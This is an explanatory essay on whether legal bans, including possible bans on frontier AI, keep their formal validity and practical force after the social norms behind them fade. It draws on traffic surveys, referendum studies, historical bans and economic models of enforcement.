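# Do Legal Bans on Dangerous Technologies Outlast Changes in Social Norms?

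## What does it mean for a legal ban to outlast a social norm?

Societies restrain dangerous practices mainly through laws that forbid and punish them, and through social disapproval that makes life unpleasant for anyone who engages in them. The two often go together, as with drink-driving, but either can exist alone, and they can fade at different speeds. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have mostly studied this relationship through ordinary conduct such as duelling, drinking and driving. The same issue arises for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), because a ban that legislators pass while voters are alarmed may have to work after the alarm has gone.

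A legal ban is a rule by which a state or treaty forbids a practice and attaches a penalty to it. A social norm is a shared expectation about what people do and should do, which people enforce through approval, shame or exclusion. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, make the same distinction, since they hold that a norm needs no government to announce or enforce it. The penalties can still be heavy. In their example, a drunk driver crashes into a bus and kills a child. Before any court acts, he has wrecked his car and feels guilty, his neighbours look down on him, his employer learns that he is an alcoholic, the child's parents condemn him and the community shuns him.

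Public opinion is what people tell pollsters they favour, whereas a norm depends on what people believe about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of the others would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A norm can then survive with hardly anyone believing in it, so a poll may show a change of mind well before behaviour shifts.

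State capacity is the staff, money, information and legal powers that a state has for detecting and punishing violations.

### The speed limit as an example

Law, opinion and norm differ on American freeways. The law is the posted speed limit, and opinion supports it. *2022-2023 National Survey of Speeding Attitudes and Behaviors* (Cosby, Bailly and colleagues, 2024) reports a US government survey of 5,680 drivers, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023, in which 87% agreed that everyone should obey the speed limit because it is the law. But 91% also agreed that people should keep pace with the flow of traffic. At least 78% must have agreed with both statements, though drivers can't do both when traffic is moving faster than the limit.

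The social norm for driving speed differs from the legal limit. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 58 drivers and surveyed more than 16,000 for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. Drivers generally thought speed limits were appropriate but didn't think they had to comply strictly, and many considered about 10 mph over the limit acceptable. They also expected police to start enforcing at 10 to 12 mph over, so the norm roughly matches the enforcement they expect rather than the posted limit. It isn't clear whether drivers adopted this norm because police tolerate it or the reverse.

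Enforcement matters to drivers, though. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding* reports that, in the same research, 79% of drivers said they slow down to avoid a ticket, and 72% said they do so to avoid a crash.

The norm against speeding partly survives. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, people comply with a norm when they believe both that others follow it and that others think they ought to. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) asked about 2,700 US drivers questions that bear on each belief. Some 83% said that people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, but only 41% expected complete disapproval, compared with 86% for drink-driving. This suggests that the belief that one ought not to speed has weakened. The belief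 that others don't speed has largely gone, since 91% said that drivers in their neighbourhood went too fast on freeways at least sometimes. Some 48% said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past 30 days.

### Valid on paper, or working in practice

"The ban lasted" can mean that the ban is still valid law (formal persistence) or that it still reduces the practice it forbids (practical force). A ban with formal persistence but almost no practical force is a dead letter.

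American criminal codes contain many laws that are no longer enforced. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, uses the term "dead crimes" for offences that people openly commit, that officials have long stopped enforcing and that most people no longer think should be offences. One of his examples is a New York City rule against using a recording device in a place of public performance. Tourists filming street performers in Times Square almost certainly break this rule hundreds of times a day, and they are not punished.

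A law that has gone unenforced for decades can still be enforced. In 1953 the US Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a Washington, D.C. restaurant for refusing to serve Black customers, under two statutes that officials had not enforced for more than 75 years. A ban that remains law therefore matters even when nobody enforces it, because later officials can use it without needing a legislature to pass a new one.

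Anyone can check formal persistence by looking up the statute. Practical force is much harder to establish, since it depends on how much of the practice would go on without the ban. Counting prosecutions is the obvious shortcut, and it can mislead in both directions:

- A ban may produce no prosecutions because nobody breaks it. Roman jurists saw this, as Johnson explains: they treated a statute as lapsed only if the public had also disregarded it openly and for a long time.
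- A ban may produce a great many prosecutions or arrests and still not stop the practice. US police made 500,395 arrests for marijuana possession in 2019, slightly more than for all violent crimes combined, although nearly half of Americans over twelve had tried the drug.

A ban can even have practical force when no law exists. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology governance, recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that for centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because of a widespread, mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

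Much disagreement about the history of bans comes from mixing these two meanings. When Johnson wrote, one person could have said that the federal marijuana ban had outlasted public support by years, since Gallup found 66% of Americans in favour of legalisation in 2018, up from 12% in 1969. Another could have said that the ban had failed, since marijuana use was widespread. Both would have been right, and more evidence would not have settled the argument, because the first person meant the ban's validity and the second meant its effect. Arguments over alcohol Prohibition often mix the two meanings in the same way.

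### Four combinations of law and norm

| | Norm against the practice | No norm against the practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Law against it** | Drink-driving in the United States | Filming a street performer in New York City |
| **No law against it** | Bad table manners | Using a phone hands-free while driving |

Drink-driving is classified as it is because 97% of the drivers in Zhang and Steinbach's survey expected people important to them to disapprove of it, and only 7% admitted to having driven in the past 30 days when they thought they might be over the legal limit. Posner and Rasmusen use table manners as an example of a rule that would cost the state more to enforce than it is worth.

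The hands-free case is less certain. About 61% of drivers had talked, texted or emailed hands-free in the past 30 days. Only 20% thought this was very or extremely dangerous, and 40% wanted a law against reading or typing messages hands-free. Zhang and Steinbach did not ask whether friends and family would disapprove, so we can only infer the absence of a norm from those answers.

Where speeding belongs in the table depends on how far over the limit the driver is. Driving 5 mph over is illegal, but there is hardly any norm against it. Driving more than 20 mph over violates both the law and a norm, since 85% of the drivers in the government survey called it unacceptable. A norm can therefore loosen without disappearing, as when people stop objecting to a practice in general but still object to its extreme forms. With many technologies, this is probably more likely than the norm disappearing.

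### The two claims

A legal ban can remain law after the social norm behind it has gone, but it may lose its practical force. In that case, it outlasts the norm only on paper. If it keeps its practical force, it can protect people after they have stopped worrying, which is what advocates of a lasting ban on a dangerous technology need.

The argument for formal persistence is inertia. Legislatures keep adding crimes and rarely remove old ones, and Johnson thinks repeal is usually unlikely by the time a crime is dead. Karsteter (2025) makes a similar point about obsolete clauses in US state constitutions, which are hard to revise and which legislators have little incentive to address.

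But the claim compares bans with norms, and norms can also be hard to change. Posner and Rasmusen call them "difficult to uncreate", so although new norms may appear rarely, there are many old ones. A legislature can quickly repeal a statute by vote, but it can't repeal a norm that way. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which old patterns of behaviour collapsed abruptly, and it gives smoking in public without asking permission as a habit that quickly became unacceptable. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether bans or norms last longer. The evidence from marijuana is also mixed. As opinion shifted, a growing number of states legalised recreational use or cut the penalties, but the federal offence remained.

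The claim about practical force rests on a mechanism that Acemoglu and Jackson, in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, work out in an economic model. The state sees only a fraction of violations itself and relies on private people to report the rest. People who break the law themselves do not report others, for fear of exposure. Suppose the state detects a share *p* of violations unaided, each person deals with one randomly chosen partner, and a share *s* of people obey the law and report partners who don't. A violator's chance of being caught is then

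*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

If *p* is 5% and *s* is 90%, the chance of catching a violator is about 90%. If the norm collapses and *s* falls to 20%, that chance drops to 24%, even with the same police force and statute. (These percentages are illustrative.) The lower risk tempts more people to break the law, which lowers *s* again. State capacity affects *p*. A state that could detect 80% of violations unaided would still catch 84% of violators after the same collapse, so the claim should fail wherever the state can detect most violations unaided.

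The driving survey offers a rough check on how much the norm affects behavior. Drivers rated the chance of being caught almost identically for drink-driving (63% thought it likely) and for going 15 mph over the limit on a freeway (62%). Yet 7% reported drink-driving and 48% reported speeding. Fear of being caught can't explain a gap of that size. Disapproval is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Drink-driving carries heavier penalties, far more drivers consider it very dangerous (93% against 48% for speeding), and people probably under-report what they are ashamed of.

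### From personal conduct to technology

A risky technical practice is a technique or product whose harm falls partly on people who did not choose it. Economists call such harm a negative externality. Speeding is an example, because the people a speeding car hits have usually not agreed to the risk. Adultery and swearing are excluded even if they harm others, because neither is a technique or a product.

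Bans on personal conduct are still useful evidence because there are many of them and some are more than a century old, so we can see what happened to them as beliefs changed. Bans on whole technologies are fewer and mostly newer. But personal conduct differs from industrial practice in ways that affect both claims.

Personal conduct involves millions of people, often in private, and usually requires no special supplies. A technology may depend on a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that the state can monitor the practice by watching them. The state can then detect more violations without private reports. Acemoglu and Jackson argue that private reporting works poorly for duelling or smuggling, where lawbreakers mostly deal with each other, and better for tax evasion or unsafe products, where a firm that breaks the law often trades with firms that keep it. For both reasons, a ban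 on an industrial practice should keep its practical force longer after the norm fades than a ban on personal conduct.

Technology bans probably stay on the books for less time than bans on personal conduct such as adultery, because companies with money at stake hire lobbyists. Johnson cites an observation from 1939 that legislatures update penal codes less often than business codes. If that still holds, a technology ban would be repealed sooner than the history of personal conduct bans suggests, but would work better while it was in force.

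### Two problems in reading the record

Laws and norms often share a cause. A reactor accident can both frighten the public and prompt a ban on new nuclear plants. If the fear and the ban later fade together, both may have depended on the memory of the accident, even though the ban appears to have depended on the norm. Laws can also change norms. Acemoglu and Jackson credit the enforcement of federal civil rights law with changing norms in the US South. The most informative cases are therefore those where the law and the norm changed at different times, or where an outside authority, such as a court or a national government, changed the law while local attitudes stayed the same.

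A ban can also last because nobody wants to build what it prohibits, and we can learn little about bans from its survival. Maas notes that motives for restraint are hard to separate even in well-documented cases. States gave up some weapons projects because of risk or treaty commitments, and others because the projects looked too expensive or unworkable.

People also forget repealed bans, which distorts the record. Suppose legislatures passed 100 bans, the norm behind each one faded, and legislatures then repealed 70. Someone reading today's statute book would find only the 30 bans that outlasted their norms, and might conclude that bans nearly always do. Lists of absurd old laws are misleading in the same way, because they leave out the laws that were repealed.

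With technologies, the bias can run in the opposite direction. People remember the dangerous weapons that exist and the arms-control treaties that failed, but rarely the weapons that nobody built. Verfassungsblog's essay counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Someone who knows only the countries that now have nuclear weapons will underestimate how often states have held back, whether or not a law required it.

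## Why do bans stay on the books after opinion changes?

Laws stay on the books when a legislature does nothing. To repeal an old ban, opponents need to find a sponsor, get a vote scheduled and win it, whereas supporters only need to block one of those steps. A ban can therefore survive with little support.

### How voting rules protect existing law

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 60 votes to pass or repeal a law. It bans a practice with 62 votes in favour. Over the next twenty years voters come to accept the practice, the members follow them, and support for the ban falls to 45. The other 55 members would now vote for repeal, but they are five votes short, so the ban stays in force even though it could no longer pass.

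In this legislature, a ban needs 60 supporters to become law but only 41 to remain law, because repeal also takes 60 votes and 41 supporters leave at most 59. A sunset clause removes that advantage by ending the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which takes 60 votes each time.

| Members who support the ban | Permanent ban | Ban with a sunset clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | Stays | Legislature renews it |
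| 59 | Stays | Expires |
| 45 | Stays | Expires |
| 40 | Legislature repeals it | Expires |

The table assumes that every member who doesn't support the ban votes against it, and that renewal also takes 60 votes. With 59 supporters, the sunset clause ends a ban that a clear majority still wants. So although a permanent ban can stay in force after it loses majority support, adding a sunset clause doesn't necessarily bring the law closer to opinion.

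Legislatures can also write a ban into the annual budget by forbidding officials to spend money on licensing or carrying out the practice. The ban expires with the budget year, but renewing it may be easier than passing a separate ban each year. Members vote on the budget as a whole, and a member who dislikes the ban may still vote for the budget to avoid leaving the government without money. If the drafters start from last year's text, opponents have to find the votes to remove the ban, as they would with a permanent law.

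Renewing many laws at once similarly weakens sunset clauses, because a moratorium that legislators renew out of habit is hard to distinguish from a permanent ban. The English Parliament was already renewing laws together in the 1620s. The *Continuance, etc. of Laws Act 1623* continued some older statutes, revived others and repealed others.

Voting thresholds can't be the whole explanation, though. If 51 votes were enough in the example, the permanent ban and the ban with a sunset clause would have different outcomes only when support was exactly 50. Many legislatures have further requirements, such as approval by a second chamber or a governor, but policies decided by US state referendums also last a long time, and there a simple majority is usually enough.

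### What happened to policies that barely passed

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, tried to measure how long policies last. He traced the history of more than 800 U.S. state policies decided in close referendums since 1900, according to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, using only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because policies that pass are usually more popular, and a popular policy is likely to be law decades later whatever happened in one particular vote. A proposal that wins 50.4% of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.6%, and bad weather or an exciting race elsewhere on the ballot could have changed either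 result.

This is close to an experiment in which a coin toss decides which policies become law. If the two groups of policies later differ, the vote itself must have caused the difference. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design. They plot the later outcome against the vote share and look for a jump at the threshold for passage.

In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), a summary he posted online, Freitas-Groff reports that just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. He also estimates that passing raised a policy's chance of being in place by over 40 percentage points after 20 years and after 40 years.

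If the law followed current opinion, this gap would have closed, because the two groups started with nearly the same support. Instead, for roughly four in ten of these policies, the law a century later still depends on whether the original vote passed or failed. Many voters presumably like the law they have, so the figure doesn't measure how many old laws are unpopular. But a few more votes the other way would have given them the opposite law, so the match between law and opinion is partly luck.

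The figures also suggest that repeal is rarer than late adoption. After a century, about a fifth of the narrow winners were no longer in place, while nearly two fifths of the narrow losers were in place. Most of the losers that eventually passed did so within the first few years or decades, and the gap between the groups barely narrowed after that.

Freitas-Groff thinks that winning a vote brings a policy forward by about ten times the five years that advocacy groups often assume. His results seem to imply a figure of about 150 years, but he conceded that 50 to 100 might be better after a critic pointed out that policies can stop mattering while they are still law.

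### Why nobody repeals them

Several explanations would fit these results, and Freitas-Groff tested a number of them:

- The surviving laws might be too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. He rated the impact of each policy and also used official forecasts of its effect on public finances. Neither predicted how long policies lasted.
- They might be obsolete. When he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passing grew, because states often strike such laws from the books.
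- They might be hard to repeal. States that require more than a simple majority looked much like the others. Repeal was slightly less common there, but the estimates are noisy. The rules for getting a measure onto the ballot didn't make much difference either.
- They might have created their own support, as people got used to them or came to benefit from them. He found no evidence of this, or of people changing their minds in response to a policy.

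Zach Freitas-Groff thinks the best explanation is salience, the attention voters and politicians pay to an issue at a given time. A proposal reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, since somebody has to care enough to put it there. Interest then drifts back to its normal level, which is low for most issues, and hardly anyone campaigns to repeal the proposals that passed or revive the ones that failed. Stanford IRiSS's page about his dissertation, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, describes a game-theoretic model in which policies persist because political interest varies over time.

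The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for persistence itself, because close votes determine almost at random which policies pass, but not which issues lose attention. Still, policies that had more news coverage before the election campaign lasted less well, as did policies that directly affected more people, which fits the explanation. Freitas-Groff describes the difference as real but not dramatic.

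Missouri voters approved guaranteed paid sick leave in November 2024 with 58% of the vote, and legislators repealed it the following year. *How Red-State Republicans Thwart the Left-Wing Desires of Their Voters* (Potts, 2025) cites this as an example of a wider trend. Sick leave affects nearly every employer and worker in the state, so the issue was unlikely to fade from public attention. Alcohol Prohibition, which took a constitutional amendment to repeal, is the best-known case of a prominent ban that voters turned against.

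This means the way a norm fades matters as well as whether it fades. A ban should be fairly safe if people gradually stop caring about the practice, because few of them will care about the ban either. It is much less safe if they come to want what the ban forbids. Opinion polls can miss this difference, since a poll that finds 55% in favour of repeal doesn't measure whether any of those people would work for it.

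The two exceptions may have opposite effects on a ban on a dangerous technology. Such a ban may directly restrict only a few companies, which should help it last. But it may also attract a lot of news coverage, and the companies it restricts have an unusually strong reason to keep raising the issue.

The referendum results apply to bans only to a limited extent. The 800 policies cover many subjects, and Freitas-Groff has too few on any one to tell whether, for instance, pollution rules behave differently. He counted a policy as in place if some version of it was, so a ban that legislators had weakened could count as still in place. His case studies of the US Congress also suggest that negotiable policies are less persistent, because bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form. He also measured whether policies were formally in place, not how much effect they had in practice.

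### When a narrow defeat doesn't last

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) also used a regression discontinuity design, but found that voters often reverse a narrow defeat within a few years. This seems at first to contradict the earlier findings.

Gill and colleagues studied 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012 on acquiring or preserving open land. Over the five years after a vote, towns that had narrowly lost held an average of 0.47 more land referendums than towns that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. When they ran a simpler comparison that ignored how close the votes had been, the results differed by an order of magnitude.

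Support also tended to rise at the second attempt. The margin improved by 10.7 points among towns that had first lost by less than 10 points. Gill and colleagues couldn't tell whether voters had got used to the idea or the first result had been unluckily low. Margins in these towns tend to return to an average of about 10 points in favour, so an unusually low result would probably be followed by a higher one.

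Freitas-Groff asked whether a particular policy was law decades later, while Gill and colleagues counted new votes on land preservation within five years. Gill and colleagues' database doesn't show whether a second vote concerned the same piece of land. Many of these votes also approved a bond to buy land, and once a town has bought a farm, later voters have no continuing rule to repeal. Their study therefore shows how long defeats last but provides very little evidence about how long laws last.

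The results for defeated proposals agree reasonably well. Nearly two fifths of the proposals that narrowly lost in Freitas-Groff's study eventually took effect, and most of the change came early, while their supporters were still around and interested. In the land votes, advocates had a strong reason to try again, because many local governments must ask voters before they borrow money or raise taxes.

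When a repeal campaign narrowly fails, its backers can try again. If repeal votes behave like land votes, a ban that has just survived a repeal vote by a point or two is more likely to be repealed in the next five years than one that nobody has challenged for decades.

### Disuse doesn't repeal a law

Desuetude is the doctrine that a law lapses after long disuse. Roman jurists accepted a form of it, but English and American courts hardly ever do. They generally treat repeal as the legislature's job, so a ban can remain valid long after officials stop enforcing it. This is why officials in Washington, D.C. could still use dormant statutes against a restaurant in 1953.

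The British Parliament also preferred explicit repeal. In the preamble to the *Statute Law Revision Act, 1887* (Irish Statute Book), it declared that enactments that had become unnecessary "by lapse of time" should still be "expressly and specifically repealed". The work is slow, and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has been clearing out old statutes since 1965. The obsolete Acts described in Law Commission (2024) include one from 1514 that barred members of the House of Commons from leaving before the end of a session without the Speaker's permission, and one from 1532 that let London butchers kill cattle within the City walls.

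Clear-outs like these work best on laws that nobody would defend, such as the butchers' privilege. Proposing to repeal an unused ban on something people still argue about will probably restart the argument, so an MP may well decide to leave the ban alone. The dormant laws most likely to remain are therefore those that could still cause trouble if someone tried to use them.

### The ban on gig mills

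In 1551 the English Parliament passed an Act "for putting down of Gig Mills". A gig mill is a machine that raises the nap on woollen cloth, a job that workers otherwise did by hand. The Act remained law for 258 years.

People did not entirely forget the Tudor ban. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, notes that London clothworkers complained about gig mills in the reign of Charles I. But by about 1802, manufacturers in Gloucestershire had been using similar machines for some time. When such machines reached Wiltshire, there were riots, and workers demanded that the authorities enforce the ban.

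A parliamentary committee reported on the demand in 1806. The new machines had the same name as the ones Parliament had banned, but it wasn't clear that they were the same. The committee mostly wanted to know whether they damaged the cloth. Once satisfied that the machines worked at least as well as human hands, it refused to support enforcement. Parliament repealed the Act in 1809, along with 31 other cloth statutes, the oldest from 1328.

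The workers presumably cared more about their jobs than about the finish of the cloth, but the old Act gave them a legal claim they otherwise lacked. The claim got them a hearing, but they couldn't get the ban enforced because by then they had few allies in Parliament. The attention they drew to the ban probably hastened its repeal.

Bans on personal conduct rarely raise the kind of doubt that arose about the machines. Adultery was recognisably the same thing in 1800 as in 1551, but machines change, and a ban that describes a machine can remain valid while it becomes unclear what it covers. The older such a ban gets, the easier it is for a court or a committee to decide that it doesn't apply.

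### Arizona's 1864 abortion law

Arizona's 1864 abortion ban, passed before statehood, made abortion a crime except to save the mother's life. The American Health Law Association's *Arizona Supreme Court Says 1864 Abortion Ban Is Enforceable* (2024) explains that the law entered Arizona's code in 1901 and remained in later versions.

In 1973 the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, and a court then barred Arizona from enforcing its abortion ban. For almost fifty years officials couldn't enforce the ban and legislators had no practical need to repeal it. It is a poor test of desuetude because, unlike the gig-mill Act, it didn't fall into disuse through neglect. But it shows how a law can survive because it has no effect.

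The US Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022. A few months earlier, Arizona's legislature had passed a separate ban on abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, which made little sense if nearly all abortions were already crimes. The dispute that followed was about implied repeal, the idea that a later law can cancel an earlier one without mentioning it. According to Justia's *Planned Parenthood v. Mayes*, the trial court lifted the injunction to allow full enforcement of the 1864 law, but the court of appeals reversed that decision.

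On 9 April 2024 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled four to two that the 1864 law was enforceable. Alliance Defending Freedom's *AZ Supreme Court upholds state’s pro-life law* quotes the court's reasoning that the 15-week law did not itself create any right to an abortion. The 15-week law had depended entirely on the federal right, which no longer existed.

According to Piatt and Goldsmith (2024), in *Memo*, the court also concluded from the legislature's long failure to repeal the ban that the legislature had intended to keep it. Planned Parenthood Arizona's *Planned Parenthood's Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2024) quotes the court as describing the legislature's "unwavering and unqualified affirmative maintenance" of an abortion ban since 1864.

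Freitas-Groff's results give a reason to doubt this kind of inference. If most old policies remain because nobody is paying attention to them, a legislature's silence is weak evidence of what it wants. Arizona's legislature had not been completely silent, since the ban had passed through several versions of the code. But what happened next suggests that its members were not firmly committed to the law.

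The state House voted for repeal on 24 April, the Senate followed on 1 May, and the governor signed the bill on 2 May, 23 days after the ruling. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Order* (2024), which gives these dates, also shows that repeal takes time even when a legislature has the votes. The new law could take effect only 91 days after the legislature adjourned. Planned Parenthood asked the court to put its ruling on hold until then. The court refused, but it suspended enforcement until 12 August so that the attorney general could consider an appeal to the US Supreme Court.

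The repeal took effect on 14 September. *Planned Parenthood Arizona v. Mayes*, an encyclopedia article on the case, records that the attorney general never enforced the old law. In November, voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution.

Arizona's legislature took 23 days to repeal a 160-year-old law, and Parliament took about seven years after the Wiltshire riots to repeal one that had lasted two and a half centuries. We can't tell from these two cases how often revival leads to repeal, because dormant laws that cause a public fight are the ones historians and reporters write about. But the cases do show that an unpopular ban kept in reserve may stay on the books only while nobody tries to enforce it, because the first serious attempt can give its opponents the attention they need to get it repealed.

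## When does a ban that conflicts with a social norm stop working?

A ban can become less effective when the norm behind it fades, because fewer people report violations. Such reports matter a great deal for some offences, such as fraud. Acemoglu and Jackson cite figures from 2014 in which tips accounted for 42.2% of initial fraud detections, management reviews for 16.0% and law enforcement agencies for only 2.2%. These figures cover only fraud that somebody found, and police may be better at detecting other crimes.

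### A tipping point

Suppose everyone would gain 20 by violating a ban, and a violator pays a fine of 100 if the state finds out. The state detects 5% of violations without help. Reports from people who comply raise that by up to 40 percentage points, depending on how many such people there are. If *s* is the share who comply, a violator's expected fine is

100 × (5% + 40% × *s*).

When 90% of people comply, the expected fine is 41, so violating doesn't pay. When only 20% comply, it is 13, which is less than the gain. The two are equal at 37.5%. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

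Compliance could therefore fall from 90% to 40% without making violation worthwhile for anyone. If it then fell to 35%, violation would become worthwhile for everyone, and once nobody complied the expected fine would be only 5. A ban might seem to work for years while the norm supporting it weakened, then stop working suddenly. Real people gain different amounts from violating a ban, so the collapse would probably be less abrupt.

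Restoring compliance is also harder than keeping it. At 90% compliance, the expected fine would still be 36 even if the state stopped looking for violations. At zero compliance, nobody reports violations, so the state would have to detect more than 20% of them itself.

### Acemoglu and Jackson's model

The example assumes that people who comply report those who don't. Acemoglu and Jackson explain why people might do this and how it affects everyone's behaviour.

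One of their examples is a pair of firms that make components for the same product. Each firm decides how much risk to take with its component, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. It has to decide before it knows who its partner will be, and chance then pairs the firms. Each firm has a level of risk it would prefer, θ, and it bears two costs that depend on its own behaviour:

*a* × (own risk − θ)² + (1 − *a*) × (own risk − partner's risk)².

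The first term is a firm's loss from departing from its own preference. The second is its loss from differing from its partner, since a careful firm's work is wasted in an unreliable product and a careless firm has trouble meeting a careful partner's standards. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to its own preference compared with fitting in. Firms also suffer from the risks that others take.

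Without a law, each firm compromises between its own preference and the average preference. If *a* is ½ and preferences are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the most cautious firm takes a risk of 0.25 and the boldest takes 0.75.

The law caps how much risk a firm may take. A firm caught above the cap pays a fine and has to reduce its risk to the cap. A law-abiding firm reports a partner that breaks the law, because this brings the partner's behaviour closer to its own and reduces the harm the partner causes it. A firm that is itself breaking the law does not report its partner, because it fears being exposed.

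Firms whose preference for risk is below some threshold then obey the law, and those above it break it. The lawbreakers may take more risk than they would if there were no law. A firm that the authorities catch is held to the legal cap whatever it chose, so its choice matters only when it meets another lawbreaker and the authorities catch neither. It therefore adjusts to what other lawbreakers do, and they are the firms most willing to take risks.

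### Why a stricter law can backfire

A lower cap makes obeying more costly, so more firms break the law. This leaves fewer firms to report violations, which makes breaking the law safer. The table applies Acemoglu and Jackson's equations to an illustrative case in which preferences are evenly spread, *a* is ½, the state detects 5% of violations unaided, the fine is 0.02 (in the same units as the costs above), and a partner's risk does negligible direct harm.

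| Cap on risk | Firms that break the law | Average risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | n/a | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | About 40% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | About 52% | 0.33 |

A cap of 0.4 works well. Lowering it to 0.3 leads two fifths of firms to break the law and doesn't reduce average risk, because the lawbreakers' extra risk cancels out the law-abiding firms' extra caution. A firm whose preferred risk is 0.8 would take 0.65 if there were no law. Under the 0.3 cap, it takes about 0.8 and goes unpunished more than a third of the time.

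The last two rows give the outcome with the lowest compliance. The same caps also allow an outcome in which everyone obeys, because each firm expects its partner to obey and to report any violation. The statute, fine and police are the same in both outcomes, and only people's expectations of each other differ. The same law can therefore succeed in one society and fail in another with a different norm.

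The result reverses if a partner's behaviour does enough direct harm. A stricter law then increases compliance, because people obey it so that they can report a dangerous partner. Bans on practices that mostly endanger strangers don't create this incentive.

### Why gradual tightening can work

Acemoglu and Jackson also consider a version in which each generation deals with an older one whose habits are already set. Suppose every firm takes a risk of 0.5, which is legal, and cares almost entirely about fitting in. The government then lowers the legal limit on risk to 0.2 for new firms.

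A new firm that obeys the law will differ from its older partner by 0.3 and lose 0.3² = 0.09 as a result. If it ignores the law and chooses 0.5, its partner won't report it, because reporting would create the same mismatch. Only the state might punish it, and the expected fine is 5% of 0.02, or 0.001. Since this is much less than 0.09, the whole generation breaks the law. Some firms will later start to obey, but lawbreaking never disappears.

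If the government lowers the cap by 0.03 at a time, obeying the first reduction costs a new firm 0.03² = 0.0009. This is slightly less than the expected fine, so new firms obey. The next generation then finds partners at 0.47, so it can accept a cap of 0.44. After ten reductions the cap is 0.2, and no firm has broken the law.

This works because the mismatch cost grows with the square of the step, while the expected fine stays the same. It also requires the government to wait after each step until people have adopted the new behaviour. The model gives a reason why a law slightly ahead of the norm might change it and one far ahead might not, but it doesn't establish whether bans can change norms in practice.

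### Tolerated violations and damage to other laws

If reporting takes some effort, nobody in the model reports small violations. Behaviour just above the cap is then illegal, but everyone expects others to tolerate it. American drivers' view that 10 mph over the speed limit is acceptable looks like an example. A norm can therefore relax a law somewhat without making it ineffective.

A law that is too strict can also weaken other laws. Someone who buys illegal drugs may not want to call the police about a burglary, for fear that they will find the drugs. Acemoglu and Jackson show that when a law turns enough people into lawbreakers, people report other offences much less, and those offences increase. They suggest that legalising minor offences may reduce serious crime more than policing them more strictly.

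Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate this theory with examples but do not test it against data. Their basic model also assumes that people who obey the law always want to report people who don't, which matters a lot for bans that outlive a norm. Somebody may go on obeying a law out of habit after ceasing to care whether others do. Reports could then mostly stop before violations increase, and a ban with high compliance would already have lost much of its protection against violations.

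### Officials and juries

In the model, a large enough fine makes everyone obey, but somebody has to impose it. In the earlier example with a gain of 20, a fine above 400 would deter violations even if nobody reported them, since 5% of 400 is 20.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2000 that police, prosecutors, judges and juries often refuse to enforce a law that conflicts with a social norm. They feel a duty to apply the law, but are reluctant to condemn people more severely than they think the conduct deserves. If the law is only a little harsher than the norm, they usually enforce it. If it is much harsher, they find reasons not to arrest, charge or convict. Their leniency then gives the public evidence that the conduct isn't so bad, which strengthens the norm that lawmakers wanted to change.

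Suppose juries convict every violator when the fine is 100, but only one in five when it is 400. Quadrupling the fine then lowers the average penalty for a detected violation from 100 to 80, and it makes the ban more fragile because the compliance needed to keep the ban working rises from 37.5% to 50%.

Kahan, like Acemoglu and Jackson, favours gradual change, but for a different reason. He argues that officials will enforce a mild penalty, that this enforcement gradually increases disapproval of the conduct, and that lawmakers can then raise the penalty. His argument applies even to a state with the capacity to detect every violation, because detection doesn't help if a jury won't convict.

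The legal scholar William Stuntz doubted that criminal law directly guides ordinary people at all. In a passage from *Self-Defeating Crimes* (2000), reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2018), he notes that even professors of criminal law rarely know much about what is illegal where they live. He argues that people avoid seriously bad behaviour because they know others think it seriously bad, and only secondarily because they could go to prison for it. In his view, criminal law mostly regulates the people who work in the legal system.

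If Stuntz is right, a ban without a norm behind it mainly gives officials a power they can use or ignore. They are unlikely to punish everyone who breaks the law, because too many people do, so they have to choose whom to punish. The ban may seriously harm those people while hardly affecting how common the practice is. His claim is less convincing for companies, which employ lawyers to find out what the law forbids.

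### Duelling in France

Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626. He and Louis XIV tried to enforce the ban, even executing officers who fought. In a 2014 working paper, Acemoglu and Jackson use the ban as their opening example of a law that failed because it conflicted with a norm. Citing a book by the historian John Lynn, they report 10,000 duels among French officers during the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, and over 4,000 deaths.

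That is nearly one duel a day, some six decades after the ban. But the figures need caution:

- Duelling was illegal, so the participants had every reason to hide it. Any count of duels is likely to be too low, perhaps by a lot.
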